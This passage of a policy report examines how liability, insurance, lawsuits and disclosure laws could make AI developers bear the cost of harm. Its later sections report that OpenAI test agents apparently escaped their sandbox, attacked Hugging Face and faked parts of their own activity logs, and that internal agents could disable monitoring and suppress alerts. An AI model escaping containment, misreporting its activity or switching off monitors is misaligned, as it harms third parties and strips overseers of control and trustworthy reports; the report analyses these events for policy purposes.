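Smokers can lower their risk by quitting, and countries can correct their tobacco policies. Smoking declined slowly in the United States and many people died in the meantime, but most people survived and could still vote for taxes or smoking bans. Some AI harms can also be corrected. For example, OpenAI replaced its flattering model update within days. But developers cannot recall published weights, and nobody could learn from a mistake that caused extinction. If the first clear evidence of a danger is the catastrophe itself, a government that waits for evidence as good as the 1964 Surgeon General's report will act too late.

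Even a less extreme danger can become difficult to remove. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 to count the computers on the internet. He lost control of it, and it infected 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about the internet's weak security for years, but many of the weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the internet's early design.

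### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a closer match than tobacco for a hazard that everyone shares, because it harmed people whether or not they drove. In the early 1920s researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and fuel containing it went on sale in 1923. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924, but the industry persuaded US officials to let sales continue. For the next four decades Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, produced much of the research on whether leaded fuel was safe.

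Everyone breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol, which was most dangerous to children because their developing brains are especially vulnerable to lead. A parent who bought unleaded fuel could do almost nothing about the neighbours' cars. Only a common rule could solve the problem. The US government began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Lead levels in American children's blood have since fallen by more than 90%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

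Drivers gave up very little when leaded petrol was phased out, because unleaded petrol also powers a car. AI has no equally simple substitute. Developers can add safeguards, but they don't yet know how to reliably remove what makes a highly capable model dangerous while keeping everything that makes it useful.

### Meta's settlement over social media

Social media resembles a chatbot more closely than a cigarette does, since it is useful software that can also be hard to stop using. In 2023, 29 US states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026), they alleged that Meta had used its platforms to ensnare young people and had misled the public about the risks. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta* adds the accusation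 most like the case against tobacco, that Meta documented the harm to children's mental health internally and failed to warn parents. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., said in a press statement quoted by News From The States that Meta had "lied". The trial began on 18 August 2026, but Meta settled eight days later, before there was a verdict on these claims.

The settlement covers 47 states and needs a court's approval. Its main terms, as the California Attorney General and Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* describe them, are:

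- Meta pays the states up to about $17 billion over ten years.
- Children get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. These limits last for five years.
- Meta blocks children's overnight use unless a parent lifts the block.
- Meta uses stronger age checks to identify users under 18 and to find children under 13.
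- An independent auditor oversees compliance.

The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) ranks Meta's settlement with US states over teen social media addiction among the largest state consumer protection settlements outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Florida did not join, and its attorney general dismissed the sum as "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

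Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Newsday, 2026), so $17 billion is about 8.5% of that, or roughly a month's sales. In equal instalments, it would cost Meta about three days' sales a year. The Associated Press put the total at up to $18 billion, which makes little difference. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement. Investors had probably expected Meta to pay something, so the rise suggests that the terms were no worse than they had feared.

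Whether a payment deters a company depends more on what it gained from the conduct than on its total revenue. If designs that keep children online bring a company an extra $2 billion in profit a year for ten years, it gains $20 billion and comes out $3 billion ahead even if it is certain to pay $17 billion afterwards. If the designs bring in only $1 billion a year, the same certain payment leaves it $7 billion worse off. But if the company sees only a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected payment is $8.5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain, so it would still go ahead. The states' announcements do not include Meta's actual gain from the conduct, which is needed to judge whether the payment was large enough.

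Meta's payment alone probably won't change much. The tobacco settlement works like a tax on each pack, whereas Meta's payment is capped and resolves past claims, so it adds little to the cost of keeping a child online for another hour. It may still deter other companies if they expect similar suits.

The limits on the product are more likely to change Meta's conduct, because they reduce how much of users' time it can sell to advertisers. Cigarette companies soon evaded some of the limits they had accepted, but Meta will have an auditor, which should make evasion harder. Still, the limits protect only the children whom Meta correctly identifies, and the daily limit expires after five years.

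Meta also urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a child who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok instead. Users could likewise switch to a rival if a court restricted only one AI developer. Such a restriction might also come too late. The states began investigating in 2021 and took five years to settle, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

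## Making developers pay for harm

A company discounts a possible penalty by the chance that it will have to pay, and an AI developer can do the same with lawsuits. Before releasing a model, it can multiply the probability *p* that the model does harm by the probability *q* that the victims then sue and win, and by the damages *D* that a court would award. The result, *pqD*, is the expected cost that liability adds to the release. It is usually smaller than the expected harm, because many victims never sue and others sue and lose.

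Courts could correct for this by awarding damages greater than the harm. Steven Shavell (2008) calculates in *Liability for Accidents* that if an injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of cases, damages of 1/*q* times the harm would make its expected payment equal the full harm. A developer that pays in only one case out of five should therefore pay five times the harm in that case. Ordinary damages aren't multiplied in this way because their purpose is to compensate the person who sued.

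### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it took too little care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as applying mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. An owner who left out the precaution was negligent if *B* < *PL*. Few precautions prevent every accident, so economists usually compare *B* with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove.

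Suppose the developer in this report's first worked example could spend $0.5 billion on a safeguard that reduced the expected harm from $8 billion to $6 billion. Leaving it out would be negligent, because it prevents four times as much harm as it costs. If every victim with a valid claim wins and the firm can pay in full, the results in billions of dollars are:

| | Release without the safeguard | Release with the safeguard | No release |
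|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, with no liability | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Firm, under negligence | −6.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Firm, under strict liability | −6.0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Society | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

With no liability, the firm releases the model without the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, it adds the safeguard but owes nothing for the remaining $6 billion of harm, so it still releases the model even though this leaves society worse off. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm too, so it doesn't release the model.

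Shavell shows that this difference is general. Both rules can lead firms to take the right amount of care, but negligence lets them do too much of a risky activity, because courts judge how carefully a firm acted and rarely whether it should have acted at all. A victim could argue that releasing the model was itself careless, but the court would then have to weigh all the model's benefits to the public against all its harms.

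Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because a firm that must pay for all the harm may refuse a release that would benefit society. This is one reason Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. General-purpose models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing, and a court applying negligence can take those benefits into account. Ramakrishnan would extend the rule so that victims could recover for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. If a model did something resembling a crime, a jury could also hear the case without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

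In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil favors strict liability and compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Victims would have much less to prove under his rule, because they would not have to identify the precaution that the developer should have taken. That is hard to do from outside the company, and nobody has settled what adequate care for a frontier model would be. Strict liability also covers dangers that no known precaution removes, where the only careful choice is to delay release. Ramakrishnan's concern matters most for models that do a great deal of good their developers aren't paid for, such as one that finds security flaws in free software.

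### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability has the advantage when firms know more about their risks than officials do, because firms can choose their own precautions and must pay for the harm if they choose badly. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must also visit firms that would never have caused harm. But the suits that do occur are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

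Regulation has the advantage over liability when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when it is unlikely to be sued.

Liability suits some AI harms well by these standards. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user has a record of the conversation and knows which company to sue, and the company can pay the damages. If a model helped someone engineer a pandemic, the developer could not pay for the harm and would be unlikely to be sued. The condition about knowledge is harder to apply, because developers know far more than officials about their own models but may not understand the most serious risks either.

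Few real risks meet all the conditions for using liability or regulation alone. In a companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either one. The legal debate about AI is over which should lead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have argued that tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should be central because it addresses the core problem directly. His case depends on finding a way to charge firms for disasters whose damages they could never afford to pay.

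### Harm too large to pay for

A firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the full harm it might cause, so that the threat of being sued deters it too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is

$5 trillion × 0.001 = $5 billion.

A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that. Even if every victim were certain to win, it would expect to pay at most

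$500 billion × 0.001 = $0.5 billion.

Now suppose that a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion but the firm's by only $0.25 billion, so the firm would not buy it. Under strict liability, the firm would have to be worth at least $2 trillion before the safeguard paid for itself.

A firm has even less incentive to adopt a safeguard that limits the size of a disaster. Reducing the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $4 billion to society and nothing to the firm, which would be bankrupt either way. Weil makes this point in Noema using the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the compensation owed exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, further harm doesn't affect the company's finances.

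A negligence rule works slightly better here. If courts would treat leaving out the safeguard as negligent, the firm can avoid liability by buying it, which saves the full $0.5 billion. That is still too little to justify a $1 billion safeguard, but the firm would buy one that cost $0.4 billion, which it would not do under strict liability. Although negligence looks like the more lenient rule, it can therefore lead to more care from a firm that could not pay for all the harm it caused.

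### Charging for near misses

After the worst catastrophes, there might be nobody left to compensate, or no court to order compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that courts act earlier, when a model has done limited harm but could easily have done far more. They would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might be such a case.

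In the example, the firm could not pay $4.5 trillion of the harm, which has an expected value of $4.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a near miss with the same cause. Punitive damages of $90 billion for a near miss would raise the firm's expected bill by $4.5 billion to $5 billion, the full expected cost to society. If the safeguard halves the chance of both the near miss and the catastrophe, it now saves the firm an expected $2.5 billion, so the firm buys it.

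The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With these figures, a near miss has to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe, or the punitive damages would also exceed what the firm is worth. Weil concedes that liability will probably deter too little if the worst catastrophes tend to happen without smaller incidents first.

Developers might also prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. This would save the firm in the example $4.5 billion and do almost nothing for the public. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one contributor agrees that this is a danger and suggests that the formula for damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the catastrophe are linked. That is sensible in principle, but a court would need to estimate both the link and the probability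 of an event that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the right penalty would be $9 billion instead of $90 billion.

American courts could not adopt the plan under current law. Punitive damages normally require reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. At that ratio, a near miss that did $10 million of damage could lead to a penalty of about $90 million, a thousandth of what the example requires.

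### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of one of his talks. A firm would then pay every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. If the firm in the example had to insure against the whole $5 trillion, a fair premium would be $5 billion, and the safeguard would reduce it to $2.5 billion.

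A safeguard lowers a developer's premium only if the insurer can see it and judge its effect. Shavell explains that an insurer that cannot observe a client's care will usually sell only partial cover, so that the client bears some of the risk and has a reason to be careful. To observe a developer's care, an insurer of frontier AI would need something like the access that Amodei promised to embedded evaluators.

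No insurer could sell a $5 trillion policy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A government that required more cover than insurers sell would in effect ban the release. A smaller requirement would still guarantee compensation for medium-sized harms and give an insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer. But the firm in the example would need at least $2 trillion of cover for the savings on its premium to pay for the safeguard.

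The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of cover, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each American nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, whoever was at fault. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

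A pool like this could give AI developers a reason to supervise each other. Suppose five developers, each worth $500 billion, promised everything they owned towards paying for a disaster caused by any of them. A safeguard that cost one firm $1 billion would still save that firm only $0.25 billion, but it would save the five together $1.25 billion, so the group would gain by making it a condition of membership. American reactor operators set up a body that inspects its members' plants, but only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, rather than when their pool began.

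The five developers' combined $2.5 trillion would cover only half of the harm. A realistic pool would be far smaller, and a liability cap like the nuclear industry's would leave the public to bear the rest. Reactor operators seldom compete for the same customers, but AI developers do, and they might use the pool's inspections to learn a rival's secrets or delay its product.

### What insurers cover now

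Insurers are moving towards excluding AI harm from ordinary policies, though it is not yet clear how far they will go. For years, general business policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the end of this "silent AI" cover. Insurers have little history on which to base prices, and one error can be repeated thousands of times. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line might pass a whole batch of faulty goods before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of claims at once.

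In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a business's products or finished work. A lawyer told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that how much insurers actually used them would become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

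Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. Without the total number of policies, we can't tell how common the exclusions are. Rosanes found no replacement product from "admitted" insurers, which hold a state licence and have their policy forms reviewed by the state. Specialist cover exists outside that market, and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of some AI products since 2018. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

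These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A builder or manufacturer that loses its insurance cover may use less AI, or may ask the developer to promise to pay for any losses. Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that Anthropic has already given some uncapped promises of this kind. The exclusions could therefore move part of the cost back to developers, at least where customers have enough bargaining power to insist, but bystanders have no such contract to rely on.

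Developers' own insurance can also fall short. Sellers adds that Anthropic's policies did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents.

### The Character.AI cases and Section 230

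Most of plaintiffs' allegations against AI developers remain unproven, and the best-known early case ended without a finding. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death.

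In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in three other states. They did not publish the terms, so other developers cannot tell from the settlement what a similar case might cost them.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies that same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state alleged that weak safeguards had exposed children to sexual conversations and encouragement to harm themselves. The company had announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Earlier lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but 44 state attorneys general had also written to AI companies about sexual conversations with children two months before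 it, so nobody can separate the effects.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American internet companies from many similar claims since 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer cannot easily claim that someone else provided them, although it might argue that they derive from the user's request. Character Technologies based its motion on free speech instead, so the ruling in Garcia's case did not settle whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers.

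Rulings on social media suggest that Section 230's protection may be weak for chatbots. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because their claim concerned the product's design and not anybody's post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that recommendations by TikTok's algorithm were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. A reply that a model writes seems even less like someone else's information than a recommendation does. But each ruling binds courts only in its own part of the country.

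### The suits against OpenAI and its rivals

Four sets of lawsuits in 2026 went beyond individual victims:

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Central allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | They marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately | OpenAI | It made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents |
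| 12 November | Four non-profits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | They knowingly build technology that they cannot control |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public |

Florida's claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with a community's health or safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses ChatGPT's makers of aiding mass shooters and encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, and seeks to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. The attorney general also said OpenAI had suppressed internal warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). That accusation resembles the strongest part of the case against tobacco companies, but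 Florida still has to prove it.

The eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of designing its models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people keep using them, and Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. On the same day, four individuals sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The group that filed their cases had already brought a dozen others, many of which a California court is handling together. In response to the states' suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

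The non-profits want a court to stop the five companies from developing dangerous models, CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the defendants themselves, whose executives have been franker than tobacco executives were. It includes the executives' estimates of the risk and Anthropic's warning about insurance. California lets private parties sue under its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the plaintiffs must first show such a loss. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the conduct it is challenging.

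California's case rests on firmer facts, since OpenAI acknowledges that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The dispute is over what the company knew and whether it was careful enough. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove that the earlier signs existed, overconfidence becomes a weaker excuse. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes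 after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Losing the profit removes the reward for a risky practice only if the company is sure to be caught. The sum also doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so the firm in the first worked example would forfeit its $2 billion profit whether outsiders had lost $1 billion or $8 billion. Civil penalties and court orders may add to the deterrent, and an order to test models more safely could protect people who would never have sued.

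### Causation, misuse and thinly spread harm

A developer owes compensation only for harm that it caused. Shavell explains that courts need this limit under strict liability because a factory that had to pay for every case of cancer nearby might close even though its products were worth more than the harm it did.

The limit is hard to apply when an attacker could have used any of several models to do the same damage. A developer can argue in its defence that the attacker would have succeeded with a rival's model or an ordinary search engine, just as it can justify a release by saying that a rival will release the same capability anyway. The defence is weaker if records show which model the attacker used. A developer may have those records when the model runs on its own computers, but not when an attacker has downloaded the model's weights. California's supreme court dealt with a similar problem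 in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its market share. That was fair because the drugs were the same, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work.

When someone uses an AI model to commit a crime, the criminal bears most of the blame but usually can't pay, so victims seek compensation from the developer. Courts often find that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the injury, unless the careless party should have guarded against that crime. A developer whose safety framework includes tests for help with cyberattacks can hardly claim that it never foresaw one, while a developer that ran no such tests could claim this more easily.

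Some harm is spread too thinly for any one victim to sue over. If a faulty model costs a million people $200 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer $20,000 to recover $200. A class action can combine such claims if they are similar enough. The law also rarely compensates people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so a hospital that pays more for cyber insurance because attacks have become cheaper usually cannot recover the extra cost. States can partly fill these gaps by suing on behalf of the whole public, without identifying each victim.

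Winning money is much easier when none of these difficulties arises, as in Anthropic's copyright settlement. The authors who sued had a list of about half a million books that the company had downloaded from pirate sites, and copyright law let them claim fixed sums without proving what each copy had cost them. They received about $3,000 a book. Victims of a cyberattack or a chatbot's bad advice seldom have such clear evidence or a right to fixed sums.

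### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union has made some of this easier for victims. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers are liable for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer whose model is part of another company's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

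Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but this is now easier. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. It also can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm along with the defect.

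Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a ransomware attack. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside commercial activity, which may exempt some open-weight models. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable. The directive does not cap compensation, but victims whose losses exceed the developer's assets still cannot recover the full amount. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people prove negligence in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

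Unless a member state has removed this defence, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard covers everyone's knowledge, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance alone. For a frontier model, though, most of that knowledge comes from the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. A worrying test result can become evidence against the company that ran the test, and a company can avoid creating that evidence by not testing.

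## Making developers disclose what they know

Disclosure rules make it harder for a developer to protect itself by not testing, because a company that must publish a risk assessment with each new model can't quietly skip the assessment. But these rules don't require developers to hold a model back. They change a release decision only if somebody acts on the information, and those who can act are often not at risk themselves.

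### Who can act on the information

Informing buyers does little to protect other people. In the first worked example, users who learned about the $8 billion of harm to others would still lose nothing by buying. Disclosure to buyers works best when they face the danger themselves, for example when an agent might delete their files.

Courts and regulators can act for people who are not customers, and company documents make cases easier to prove. The developer in the example expected to pay for 5% of the harm and would have cancelled the release if it had expected to pay for more than 25%. If better evidence doubled its share to 10%, it would still gain $1.2 billion and go ahead. Lawsuits alone would stop this release only if disclosure made them five times as effective.

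Investors care about harm to strangers mainly when the company might have to pay for it, so they add little pressure where the courts are weak. Employees may care more, since a hazard to the public threatens them too, and the best researchers have influence because a developer can't easily replace them.

Disclosure could let rivals verify that the others are holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress can end a mutual slowdown. Such verification would protect bystanders without anyone having to sue. However, disclosure would have to cover unreleased models, since a report published on launch day comes too late.

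Disclosure can also help legislators write stricter rules later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this as Anthropic's reason for supporting state disclosure laws in 2025 and early 2026, when he thought the dangers were still too unclear to regulate precisely. He now considers disclosure insufficient.

Some evidence from pollution suggests that disclosure can protect people who are not customers. Since the late 1980s, the US Toxics Release Inventory has made factories publish how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in about a decade, although stricter pollution laws and changes in how companies counted releases explain part of the fall. Neighbours could compare factories because they all reported in pounds, but AI developers have no such unit for the risk of a cyberattack or a pandemic.

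### What California, New York and Illinois require

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the main American disclosure duties come from three states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

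New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

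All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as American Legal Blogger explains. Their other main terms are:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
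| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage serious risks | Apparently none of its own | Yes, with confidential reporting channels |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
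| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Department of Financial Services has broad powers | Attorney general only |

The New York penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that in Illinois the duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. The firm regards the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers will want to operate in all three states.

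The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in the country (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments (Particle News, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*), so a company with weak commitments could pass.

#### California's law in detail

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it controls models its own staff use. This gives legal force to policies that used to be voluntary, but the company still chooses the thresholds. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

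With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Grok's images of undressed women would not qualify, nor would a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users, one at a time, to harm themselves.

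SB 53 is stricter about marginal risk than some companies' frameworks. When assessing a model's dangers, a developer may disregard information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model, such as a competitor's.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Journalists are not among the listed recipients. Most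 engineers are not covered by this protection, though an older California law lets them report violations.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 did not require a report on the attack on Hugging Face, the most prominent AI safety incident of the law's first year. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

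KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but the wording looks narrower. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the company, yet its agents faked parts of their own activity logs. One could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover this faking, but one would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

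A report to the state would not have informed the public or OpenAI's rivals. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state.

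OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. Mission Local adds that OpenAI limited the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

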